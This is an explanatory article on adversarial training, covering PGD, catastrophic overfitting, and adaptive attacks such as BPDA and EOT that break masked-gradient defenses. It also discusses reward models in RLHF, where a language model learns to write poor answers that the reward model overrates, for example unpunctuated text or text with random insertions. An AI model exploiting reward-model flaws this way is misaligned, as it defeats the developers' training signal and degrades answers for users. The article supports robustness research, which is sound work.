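# Adversarial training: why it withstood adaptive attacks on classifiers, and attempts to make reward models robust

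## Classifiers, reward models and what it means to attack them

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning model harder to attack. During training, an attack alters the examples to raise the current model's error, and the model then learns from the altered versions. The method was developed mainly in image classification, where researchers reported in 2013 that changes too small to notice could change a neural network's answer. Many defenses followed, and most failed against attacks designed specifically for them, but adversarial training kept most of its measured protection. Developers of language models now face a related problem with reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training, because a language model can learn to write poor answers that score well. Several groups have tried using adversarial training to make reward models more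 robust.

### Classifiers and adversarial examples

An image classifier takes an image's pixel values and returns a score for each class. Its answer is the class with the highest score. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, frog, ship and truck. Of these, 10,000 are test images (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). Each image measures 32 by 32 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue value per pixel, so it is a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. Researchers usually divide these by 255 to get values between 0 and 1.

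Training requires a loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and 0.1 gives about 2.30. The training program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights, moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats many thousands of times.

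The loss also has a gradient with respect to the input. It measures how quickly the loss would rise if each pixel value increased slightly while the weights stayed fixed. For a CIFAR-10 image, this gradient is a list of 3,072 numbers, one per pixel value. Ordinary training doesn't use it, but an attacker can use it to work out how to change the pixels so that the classifier gets the image wrong.

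An adversarial example is an input altered or constructed to make a model give a wrong output. The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported that an imperceptible, non-random change to a test image could arbitrarily change a network's prediction. Many of the altered images also caused errors in other networks, including ones with different numbers of layers or different training images. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of two pictures of a panda that look identical to a person, but the classifier labels only one correctly.

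*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers an explanation of why such small changes are enough, starting from a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs. An attacker who may change each input by at most ε can raise the output most by adding ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracting ε wherever it is negative. With *n* inputs and an average weight size of *m*, the output rises by ε × *m* × *n*. For the 3,072 inputs of CIFAR-10, an ε of 8/255 (about 0.031) and weights of size 0.01, the output rises by about 0.96, although no input moves by more than about 3% of its range. Random noise that adds or subtracts ε with equal probability at each input mostly cancels out, and typically changes the output by about 0.017, some 55 times less.

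Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to apply. Their attack uses the input gradient to move every pixel value by ε, in a single step, in the direction that should increase the loss. On a preprocessed version of CIFAR-10, with an ε of 0.1, it raised a convolutional network's error rate to 87.15%. The success of such a simple attack supports the linear account, as they argued, but doesn't rule out other causes.

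### What the attacker may do and know

An attacker with no limits can always succeed, for example by replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. Any claim of robustness therefore needs a threat model, which states the limits on the attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) divides the threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The attacker's goal may be to cause any wrong answer or a particular one, which is harder. A strong claim of robustness should therefore cover attackers who accept any wrong answer.

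For images, capabilities usually come down to a limit on the size of the change. Write δ for the list of changes to the pixel values. Two measures of its size are common:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, and the L2 norm is the straight-line distance. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of defenses, uses the customary CIFAR-10 limits of 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2. Under the L-infinity limit, an attacker can change all 3,072 values at once by up to 8 steps each on the 0-to-255 scale. Under the L2 limit, an attacker can change every value equally by only about 2.3 steps, or change a single value by half its range. A change that uses the full 8/255 everywhere has an L2 norm of about 1.74, more than three times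 the L2 limit.

Croce and colleagues rely on limits small enough that the correct label should stay the same. A slightly altered image of a frog, for example, should still be labelled "frog", so nobody has to look at the altered image to know the right answer.

Not everyone accepts these limits as a good test. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that attacks at 8/255 are unrealistically strong, since even simple detectors identify the altered images almost perfectly, and that results on such small images don't generalize well to larger ones. Carlini and colleagues concede that such limits match real threats poorly, but defend them as a necessary, though not sufficient, test because a model that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too. This defense seems right but incomplete. A precise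 limit also lets two research groups compare results, which *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) counts among the main reasons for having one.

An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box access, where they have the network's architecture, its weights and the details of the defense, to black-box access, where they have none of these and can at most send inputs and read outputs. Researchers mostly test in the white-box setting, following Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. A defense that survives white-box attacks also survives black-box attacks, but the reverse isn't always true.

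Testing a network only with adversarial images computed on another network can greatly overstate its robustness. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) attacked one of their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated steps along the input gradient and stays within the allowed limit. The network classified 87.3% of test images correctly with no attack, and 50.0% after seven PGD steps computed on the network itself. When they computed the same attack on a separately trained copy and tested the original network on the resulting images, its accuracy was 64.2%. With images computed on a copy that had only ordinary training, its accuracy was 86.0%, almost the same as with no attack.

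### Why a robustness score is an upper bound

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after a given attack within the threat model. On the RobustBench leaderboard, as of April 2026, a network with ordinary training has a clean accuracy of 94.78% but a robust accuracy of 0.0%.

An ideal evaluation would measure the share of test images for which *no* allowed change produces an error. Trying every change is impossible, because at 8/255 each pixel value has up to 17 possible settings, which gives a single image around 17 to the power of 3,072 altered versions. Croce and colleagues note that the exact calculation is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no efficient general method is known or expected. Random sampling does not help much either. Carlini and colleagues point out that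 if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

Researchers measure robust accuracy by running an attack and counting the images the network still classifies correctly. A successful attack shows that an image has an adversarial example, but a failed attack may have missed one. The measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, and stronger attacks lower that bound. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network kept 56.1% accuracy against a one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. RobustBench lists their defense at 44.04% under AutoAttack, a standard test that uses a fixed ensemble of four attacks.

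That is a modest decline, and other defenses have fared far worse. Croce and colleagues describe one with a published robust accuracy of 52.4%, which AutoAttack reduced to 18.50%. When they reran one of the four component attacks from 30 random starting points instead of one, the figure fell to 7.40%. Both drops came from a better search, since the network itself did not change. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out the asymmetry behind such cases in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*: an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that none does. Some methods can prove a lower bound on robust accuracy, but the bound is often far below the true figure, especially if the network was not trained to make such a proof possible.

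### Reward models

A classifier learns from correct labels, but a request such as "summarize this post" has no single correct answer, and it is hard to write a formula for a good one. People can still say which of two summaries they prefer, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns these comparisons into a training signal. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes a repeatable process in which developers collect human comparisons of responses, fit a reward model to them, and train the language model to score well on the reward model.

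The reward model is usually a language model itself. As *OpenRLHF* (2024) describes the standard recipe, developers take a model that has already learned from human demonstrations, remove the final layer that would produce words, and train it to read a prompt and a response and return a single number. The data are preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt *x*, the response that a person preferred, $y_w$, and the response that the person rejected, $y_\ell$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the 1950s for paired comparisons, the probability that a person prefers $y_w$ depends only on the difference between the two scores. The loss for one pair is

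$$-\log \sigma\big(R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_\ell)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where *R* is the reward model's score. Suppose the preferred response scores 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5. The difference is 1.5, which σ turns into a probability of about 0.82, and the loss is about 0.20. If the scores were the other way round, the probability would be 0.18 and the loss 1.70. Training lowers the loss by pushing the preferred response's score up relative to the other.

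Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change the loss, so a score on its own has no fixed meaning. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, therefore shifts the scores so that human-written demonstrations average zero. A more serious limitation is that the loss is computed only on responses in the data set, so it doesn't directly constrain the score of a response unlike any that people have compared.

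The language model under training is called the policy. For each prompt it writes a response, the reward model scores the response, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, write the standard objective as

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y) - \beta\, D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{SFT}(\cdot|x)\big)\big]$$

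Here π is the policy and $\pi_{SFT}$ is the model it started from. The second term is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from $\pi_{SFT}$. It is the logarithm of how many times as likely each response has become, averaged over responses that the policy writes. A response that is now 20 times as likely contributes about 3.0. With β at 0.1, that takes 0.3 off its reward. The InstructGPT paper says the penalty is there to mitigate overoptimization, the stage at which the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality of the responses falls.

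Measuring a fall in quality requires a standard other than the reward model. This standard, the gold reward, comes from human ratings or a larger model standing in for them. It also gives reward models a counterpart to misclassification. Bukharin and colleagues count an attack as successful when it produces two responses to the same prompt that the reward model and the gold reward rank in opposite order. They found that leading reward models gave high scores to responses with no punctuation and to responses with random text in the middle.

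Both settings therefore involve a learned function and a search for inputs on which it errs. Against a classifier, the search covers small changes to an image and aims for a high loss. In RLHF, it covers responses and aims for a high reward. Nobody designs the policy as an attacker, but a response that the reward model overrates gets as much reward as a good one, so training makes both more likely. For classifiers, the defense that lasted was adversarial training, which runs the search during training and teaches the network the right answer on the inputs it finds. Does this also work for a reward model, where the search is the training of a policy?

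## How adversarial training with projected gradient descent works

Ordinary training lowers a network's average loss on unaltered images. That objective gives no credit for getting altered images right, so Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, argue that nobody should be surprised when ordinary networks fail on them. Adversarial training uses a different objective, which replaces the loss on each image with the highest loss that any allowed change to the image could cause. In their 2017 paper, Mądry and colleagues wrote it as

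$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here θ is the network's weights, *x* an image, *y* its correct label and *L* the loss. *S* is the set of changes δ the threat model allows, and the expectation is an average over images. The inner maximization is the attack, which searches for the change that raises the loss most while the weights stay fixed. The outer minimization is the training, which adjusts the weights to lower the loss the attack reached. Statisticians have studied min-max problems of this form since Abraham Wald's work in 1939.

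A small value of this objective would be a strong guarantee against any attack limited to the allowed changes. If the cross-entropy loss on an image is below 0.69, the network gives the correct class more than half the probability and so answers correctly. If the *maximum* loss over all allowed changes is below 0.69, none of those changes can cause an error on that image. But nobody can compute this maximum for a large network. Training has to use an attack instead, and the tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models* notes that gradient search gives only a lower bound on the true maximum.

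### One training step

Mądry and colleagues used PGD as the attack. On CIFAR-10, they ran seven steps of size 2 with the usual limit of 8 per pixel, both on the 0-to-255 scale.

1. For every pixel value of every image, the program draws a random starting change between −8 and 8.
2. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values of the altered image. It then moves each value by 2, up if its gradient is positive and down if it is negative.
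3. It projects the result back into the allowed set. A change that has gone past 8 returns to 8, and a pixel value outside the range from 0 to 255 returns to the nearest end of the range.
4. After seven rounds of steps 2 and 3, it computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, using the altered images and their original labels, and updates the weights.

In symbols, steps 2 and 3 together are

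$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_S\big(\delta + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta L(\theta, x+\delta, y))\big)$$

where α is the step size and $\Pi_S$ is the projection. Under an L-infinity limit the projection is just clipping. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) proves that clipping to the two limits one after the other, in either order, gives the nearest allowed image. This isn't true in general for the L2 limit.

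If a pixel's change starts at 3 and its gradient stays positive, the change goes to 5, then 7, then 9, which the projection cuts back to 8, where it stays. A change that starts at −6 reaches 8 on the seventh step. If the gradient's sign flips along the way, the change reverses direction. An attack that takes one large step can't reverse, because it uses only the gradient at its starting point.

The weights stay fixed during steps 1 to 3, and the program discards the altered images after step 4. A change that fooled the network before the update may not fool it afterwards, so the attack starts again from a new random point the next time the same image comes up. For this reason, Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in running the attack from several starting points within a single batch. Seven attack steps require seven extra gradient computations for each weight update, so training takes several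 times as much computation.

### What the worst case does to the weights

A linear classifier with two input features shows how adversarial training changes what a model learns. Let the weights be (2, −1), the input (0.5, 0.2) and the correct label +1. The score is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.8. The margin is the score multiplied by the label, so it is also 0.8. The classifier is correct when the margin is positive.

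The worst change of size ε lowers the first input and raises the second, so the margin becomes 2(0.5 − ε) − (0.2 + ε) = 0.8 − 3ε. The answer is still right at ε = 0.1, where the margin is 0.5, but wrong at ε = 0.3, where it is −0.1. As in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model, the margin falls by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is 3 here. A single signed gradient step finds this worst case exactly because the gradient of a linear score is the same everywhere.

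The weights (1, 0), which ignore the second input, have a margin of 0.5 on the unaltered input and 0.5 − ε in the worst case. Without an attacker, (2, −1) has the larger margin, 0.8, but at ε = 0.3 its worst-case margin is −0.1, compared with 0.2 for (1, 0). The worst-case margins are equal at ε = 0.15, and above that (1, 0) has the larger one.

Gradient descent moves in the same direction. Suppose the loss is log(1 + e^(−margin)) and the learning rate is 1. One step on the unaltered input (0.5, 0.2) takes the weights from (2, −1) to about (2.16, −0.94), and the worst-case margin at ε = 0.3 only improves from −0.10 to −0.04. One step on the altered input (0.2, 0.5) mostly shrinks the second weight, taking the weights to about (2.10, −0.74), and the worst-case margin rises to 0.05.

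If this were the only training example, the second weight would end up near zero. A positive weight *v* on the second input adds 0.2*v* to the margin, but the attacker can take away 0.3*v*. A negative weight lowers the margin even without an attack, and the attacker can lower it further. The first input is still worth using, because each unit of weight adds 0.5 and the attacker can take away only 0.3. Ordinary training would have raised the second weight until it was positive, since the input is weak evidence for the right answer. Adversarial training drops inputs whose evidence is weaker than the change an attacker can make to them.

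### Danskin's theorem and its gaps

The worst change depends on the weights, so it moves whenever they move. It isn't obvious that a program may find the worst change, freeze it, and then take an ordinary gradient step as if it were part of the data. The usual justification is a theorem from John Danskin's 1967 book on max-min problems and weapons allocation. Write φ(θ) for the highest loss over all allowed changes to one image. If the loss has a continuous gradient in the weights and exactly one change δ* attains the maximum, then

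$$\nabla \varphi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta,\, x+\delta^*,\, y)$$

The gradient of the worst-case loss is therefore the ordinary gradient at the worst-case input. In the linear example at ε = 0.3, the worst-case margin is 0.5*w*₁ + 0.2*w*₂ − 0.3(|*w*₁| + |*w*₂|). At weights (2, −1), its derivatives are 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 and 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. Holding the altered input fixed at (0.2, 0.5) gives the same derivatives.

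Mądry and colleagues acknowledge two gaps between the theorem and their networks. One is that the networks contain rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input through unchanged. ReLUs create kinks in the loss, where the gradient jumps. They argue that the kinks take up no volume, so training will almost never land on one. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* gives a version of the theorem for functions with kinks, under some technical conditions, but that version still requires an exact maximizer.

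Danskin's theorem requires a true maximum of the loss, but PGD stops at a local maximum, where no small change raises the loss further, although a higher maximum may exist elsewhere. Mądry and colleagues reply that a local maximum is the true maximum of some smaller region, and that the theorem applies to that region. Their argument is correct, but it shows only that the weight update lowers the loss on the adversarial example PGD found. The worst-case loss over the whole allowed set, which training aims to minimize, may not fall.

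*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* gives an example in which an inexact attack can stall training. The model has one weight θ, which starts at 1, and one input *x* between −1 and 1. Its loss is max(θ*x*, 0)². The worst input is *x* = 1, where the loss is 1 and a gradient descent step would lower θ. But the input gradient is zero at *x* = 0, so an attack may stop there. The loss and its gradient with respect to θ are both 0 at that point, so training leaves θ unchanged. An attack from a random starting point would get stuck half the time, since the loss is flat for every negative input.

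A more basic problem arises when several changes to the input tie for the highest loss. Mądry and colleagues stated, as a corollary of the theorem, that a gradient step computed at any one of them lowers the worst-case loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, showed with a counterexample that this is false, whatever the learning rate. Suppose a model has two weights, and two changes to the input cause the same loss, with weight gradients (1, 2) and (1, −2). A small step against the first gradient, with learning rate *t*, lowers the first loss by 5*t* but raises the second, and therefore the worst-case loss, by 3*t*. A small step in the direction (−1, 0) would lower both. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) similarly notes that making a model less sensitive to one adversarial example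 doesn't guarantee that it is less sensitive to the others.

Latorre and colleagues built a method that approximates the steepest safe direction from several adversarial examples at once. On CIFAR-10, robustness rose faster early in training and more steadily than with PGD. But plain PGD training did better on networks that combine ReLUs with batch normalization, a common layer that rescales internal values. Latorre and colleagues say current theory can't explain this.

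The theorem therefore motivates adversarial training, but the evidence that it works has to come from experiments. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training on both of their datasets. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) likewise says that the theorem does not strictly apply, but that the trained networks seem robust in practice, at least to the kind of change used in training.

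### Many maxima of similar height

If PGD often stopped at poor local maxima, training on its output would miss inputs with much higher loss. Mądry and colleagues checked whether this happens by running PGD repeatedly from random points around the same image, using images from CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale handwritten digits. In each run the loss climbed quickly and then levelled off. For a handful of test images they repeated the attack from 100,000 starting points, and the final losses fell in a narrow range with no extreme outliers. The final losses were also much lower on adversarially trained networks than on ordinary ones.

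The runs ended at different points, about as far apart as random points in the allowed set, and the directions of the changes were nearly at right angles to each other. Along a straight line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. These results suggest that the loss has many separate peaks of about the same height, so finding any one of them is almost as good as finding the highest.

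From this, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only the gradients of the loss with respect to the input will find inputs with much higher loss than PGD does. A network that resists PGD would then resist every such "first-order" attack. They compare this with modern cryptography, which protects only against attackers with limited computing power. Most optimization in machine learning uses first-order methods, so a defense against all first-order attacks would cover nearly every attack in use.

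The restarts are good evidence that PGD is consistent, but weaker evidence that it finds the worst case. As Mądry and colleagues note, a hundred thousand runs of the same method could all miss a narrow peak. Two attacks that reach similar loss values can also differ in whether they fool the classifier, because a slightly higher loss may turn a right answer into a wrong one when an image is near the decision boundary. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* found that attacks with different algorithms and loss functions changed images in visibly different patterns, and that combining several attacks could give a lower robust accuracy than any one of them alone. So the strict form of the conjecture looks doubtful. A looser form, that other attacks do only slightly better than PGD, fits the small drop that AutoAttack caused in the robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10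 network.

### Network size and results

A network that is too simple can't become robust, even if the attack used in training is perfect. A robust classifier has to separate the boxes around images rather than just the points that represent them, and this can require a much more complicated boundary. Mądry and colleagues tested this on MNIST with a very small convolutional network, with two filters in its first layer and four in its second, and then kept doubling its size. When trained against PGD, small networks that could learn the digits with ordinary training gave the same answer for every image. The loss on adversarial examples fell as the networks got larger.

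On CIFAR-10, a standard residual network trained with PGD had a clean accuracy of 79.4% and a robust accuracy of 43.7% against twenty PGD steps. A network ten times as wide reached 87.3% and 45.8%, a gain of about eight points in clean accuracy but only two in robust accuracy. With ordinary training, the wide network kept only 3.5% accuracy under the same attack, so size did little without adversarial training.

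The paper reports accuracies of more than 89% on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks tried. On MNIST, attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and training used forty PGD steps of size 0.01. With ordinary training, the same architecture had 99.2% accuracy on clean images but only 6.4% against a one-step attack. With adversarial training, its accuracy was 98.8% on clean images, 95.6% against the one-step attack and 93.2% against forty steps of PGD. The lowest accuracy in the paper's tests of this network was 89.3%, against a hundred PGD steps from each of twenty random starting points.

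To explain why MNIST went so much better, Mądry and colleagues looked inside the network and found that it used only three of the 32 filters in its first layer, each with a single non-zero weight. Such a filter scales a pixel and sets everything below a threshold to zero. If a pixel is more than 0.3 below the threshold, no allowed change to it affects the rest of the network. This works well for digits, whose pixels are mostly near black or near white. It wouldn't work for photographs, where the useful information lies in shades between the extremes, so the MNIST result is probably weak evidence about harder images. When the researchers copied these features by hand into networks without adversarial training, PGD still fooled those networks on every test image.

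The protection also depends on the limit used in training. The networks did as well or better against smaller changes, but the MNIST network's accuracy dropped sharply soon after the attack's limit passed 0.3. Mądry and colleagues called the CIFAR-10 result significant but "still far from satisfactory". They published both networks and invited others to attack them, and later attacks lowered the networks' accuracy only modestly.

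### Single-step training and catastrophic overfitting

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a one-step attack from Goodfellow and colleagues, produces training images with much less computation than PGD. When the limit on pixel changes is small, the loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM finds nearly the same changes as PGD. At a limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, however, the wide network that Mądry and colleagues trained on FGSM images correctly classified 90.3% of unaltered test images and 95.1% of FGSM images, but 0.0% of images altered by seven steps of PGD.

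Oddly, the attacked images were easier to classify than the originals. The attack uses the correct label to compute the change, so the change can reveal the label, and a network trained on only this kind of change can learn to infer the label from it. Researchers call this label leaking.

A network can also do well on FGSM images without becoming robust if its loss surface bends in the right way. Suppose that, in some direction, the loss rises until the change reaches 4/255 and then falls back to its starting level at 8/255. FGSM jumps straight to 8/255, where the loss is no higher than at the start. PGD moves 2/255 at a time, reaches the peak at 4/255 and stays near it. Training on FGSM images lowers the loss only where FGSM lands, so this bending satisfies the training objective as well as real robustness does. *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*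 (2022) describes the same effect in real networks, where a sudden increase in the curvature of the loss makes FGSM useless as an attack.

Testing with FGSM alone hides the problem. Mądry and colleagues cite an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy against FGSM with pixel changes of up to 0.7 on a 0-to-1 scale. An attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image a uniform grey, so no classifier could be 70% accurate against every attack of that size.

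These failures gave single-step training a bad reputation. In *Fast is better than free* (2020), Wong, Rice and Kolter found that a small change could make it work, and described how it fails. The network first becomes reasonably robust, then, within a couple of passes through the training data, its accuracy against PGD drops to 0%, even on the training images. They called this catastrophic overfitting because the network has overfitted to the attack. In a run reported in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), the collapse came around the thirteenth pass, and accuracy against FGSM jumped as accuracy against PGD fell.

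Wong and colleagues changed the single step to start from a random point in the allowed set instead of from the unaltered image. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results at a limit of 8/255, with robust accuracy measured by fifty PGD steps from each of ten starting points. The third column is the calculated share of pixel changes that end up exactly at the limit, assuming every gradient is non-zero and no pixel hits the end of its range.

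| Starting point | Step size | Changes exactly at the limit | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered image | 8/255 | 100% | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Random | 8/255 | 50% | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random | 10/255 | 62.5% | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random | 16/255 | 100% | 86.05% | 0.00% |

With a step of 16/255, even a pixel that starts at −8/255 reaches the limit on the other side, so the random start does not affect where it ends. Training collapsed in both settings that put every change at the limit. Wong and colleagues attribute this to the network becoming robust only at the values it sees in training. In support, they found that PGD changes against collapsed networks tended to lie between zero and the limit, while those against robust networks lay mostly near the limit. Starting from the previous batch's change also worked, with a robust accuracy of 42.37%, so the start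 does not have to be uniformly random.

The same explanation accounts for the unreliable results of an earlier random start, which Tramèr and colleagues tried in 2017. Their method first moved each pixel up or down by half the limit ε and then took a gradient step of the same size, so the total change to each pixel was −ε, 0 or ε. When Wong and colleagues ran this method on MNIST with ten random seeds, robust accuracy averaged 34.58%, with a standard deviation of 36 points. With a uniform start and a full step, the average was 86.21% and the standard deviation was less than one point.

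A PGD test gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so Wong and colleagues also trained two small MNIST networks, one with FGSM and one with PGD, and used an exact solver to check every change of up to 0.1. The solver proved that the FGSM network classified 96.8% of test images correctly under all such changes, and the PGD network 96.7%. This is strong evidence that single-step training can produce real robustness, though only for small networks on an easy dataset.

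Wong and colleagues conclude that a defender doesn't need a strong attack during training, as long as the attack covers the whole allowed set. The evidence only partly supports their conclusion, which contradicts the advice of Mądry and colleagues to use the strongest attack available. Variety clearly matters, since a random start raised robust accuracy from 0% to 44% with no extra steps. But strength also helped, since seven-step PGD reached 50.69% with the same network and the same techniques to speed up training, more than four points above the best single-step result.

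The random start may also only delay the collapse. Wong and colleagues' single-step runs on CIFAR-10 lasted 30 passes through the data. In the longer runs of *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (2021), plain FGSM training collapsed after about 30 passes and the version with a random start after about 180. Wong and colleagues also propose a safer remedy, which is to run a five-step PGD attack on one batch of training images after each pass and stop training if accuracy against it suddenly drops. This partly rescued both of the collapsed settings in the table, which reached robust accuracies of 38.86% and 40.38% and clean accuracy of about 71%.

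Nobody has fully explained why the collapse is so sudden. *ZeroGrad* (2021) says this of earlier accounts and attributes the collapse to pixels whose gradients are close to zero. FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, so it changes these pixels by the full amount even though they hardly affect the loss. A tiny shift in the weights can then reverse the direction of the change. Methods based on this idea prevented the collapse in the paper's experiments, but the paper doesn't explain why the large weight updates that follow destroy robustness.

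## How adaptive attacks broke most other defenses

A network that collapses during single-step training looks robust because FGSM can no longer find the inputs that fool it. Many published defenses looked robust to PGD for much the same reason. PGD follows the input gradient to increase the loss. If a defense makes that gradient unreliable, PGD fails, but the adversarial examples still exist and another attack may find them.

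Researchers call this effect gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" when the defense's design makes masking inevitable, and they distinguish three kinds. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, often because the defense contains an operation with no useful derivative. Stochastic gradients vary from run to run because the defense uses randomness. Vanishing or exploding gradients come from defenses that run a long chain of computations before classifying an image. Athalye and colleagues built an adaptive attack for each kind, designed with full knowledge of the defense.

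### Shattered gradients

Thermometer encoding, which Buckman and colleagues proposed in 2018, replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones. With ten levels, entry *k* is 1 if the value is above *k*/10 and 0 otherwise, so 0.68 becomes 1111110000. As the pixel gets brighter, each entry jumps once from 0 to 1. Its derivative is zero except at that jump, so the gradient that reaches the pixels is zero too.

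Athalye and colleagues attacked it with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which uses the real defense to compute the loss and a smooth substitute to compute the gradient. One step works like this:

1. The program encodes the current image exactly as the defense does, runs the network and computes the loss.
2. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each entry of the code, which ordinary backpropagation can do.
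3. To get from the code back to the pixels, it treats each entry as a ramp, min(max(*x* − *k*/10, 0), 1), where *x* is the pixel value. The ramp has a slope of 1 at every level below the pixel value and 0 at every level above it. For a pixel at 0.68, the estimated gradient is therefore the sum of the gradients of the first six entries.
4. It moves each pixel according to the sign of this estimate, projects the image back into the allowed set and returns to step 1.

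The estimate is crude, because raising the pixel from 0.68 to 0.71 actually switches on the seventh entry, whose ramp is still flat at 0.68, and leaves the first six unchanged. Athalye and colleagues found that such gradients are still good enough over many iterations, although the attack often needs more of them. However, the attack should not use the substitute in step 1. When they used it there as well, the attack was many times weaker against thermometer encoding and failed completely against another defense, presumably because it was searching for the errors of a different network.

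Buckman and colleagues had designed their own attack for the encoded images, and it left 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 0.031, or about 8/255. BPDA left 1% at half that limit and 0% at the full limit. Buckman and colleagues had also combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy. BPDA reduced that to 30%, less than adversarial training achieves on its own.

BPDA is even simpler against defenses that clean up an image before classifying it, for example by JPEG compression or rounding pixel values. The cleaned image is close to the original, so the attacker can compute the gradient as if the cleaning step returned its input unchanged. Guo and colleagues tested five such transformations on ImageNet, a large photo dataset, and reported more than 60% accuracy for the strongest. BPDA, combined with averaging where the transformation was random, reduced that accuracy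 to 0%.

### Stochastic gradients

Xie and colleagues (2018) defended an ImageNet classifier by scaling each image from 299 by 299 pixels to a random size between 299 and 330, then adding a randomly placed black border to bring it up to 331 by 331. This gives 12,528 possible versions of an image, and a change that fools the network in one version may not work in another. They tried attacking a small fixed set of versions at once, and the classifier still correctly labeled 32.8% of the images it had originally got right. They dismissed an attack on a larger set as computationally impossible.

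Expectation over transformation (EOT) doesn't need to go through all the versions. It raises the average loss over the random choices *t*, and relies on the fact that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[L(f(t(x)),y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x L(f(t(x)),y)\big]$$

At each step, the attack samples several sizes and positions, computes the gradient through the resizing and the network for each one, and adjusts the pixels using the average gradient. It draws a new sample at the next step, so it can't overfit to a fixed set the way Xie and colleagues' attack did.

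Suppose a pixel's gradient is normally distributed across random draws, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3. A single draw has the wrong sign about 37% of the time, so PGD often moves the pixel the wrong way. EOT averages many draws, and the mean of 30 has the wrong sign only about 3% of the time. Against random resizing, EOT reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0%, even when Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the classifier in ten out of ten trials.

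Their result for another randomized defense needed a correction. *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* (2018) describes a method that randomly drops some of the values passing between a network's layers and scales up the rest. Athalye and colleagues attacked it by averaging ten gradients per step and reported 0% accuracy. *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (2020) later showed that the team had attacked a wrong, weaker version of the defense, and that their attack didn't work on the correct one. A different use of BPDA still brought accuracy down to 0.1%, so their conclusion that the defense could be broken was right.

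### Vanishing and exploding gradients

Defense-GAN, by Samangouei and colleagues (2018), uses a generator *G*, a network trained to turn a short list of numbers *z* into a realistic image, here a handwritten digit. To classify an image *x*, the defense runs many steps of gradient descent to find the *z* whose output is closest to *x*, then classifies *G*(*z*) instead of *x*. Ideally this removes the attacker's changes, since the generator produces only images that look like real digits.

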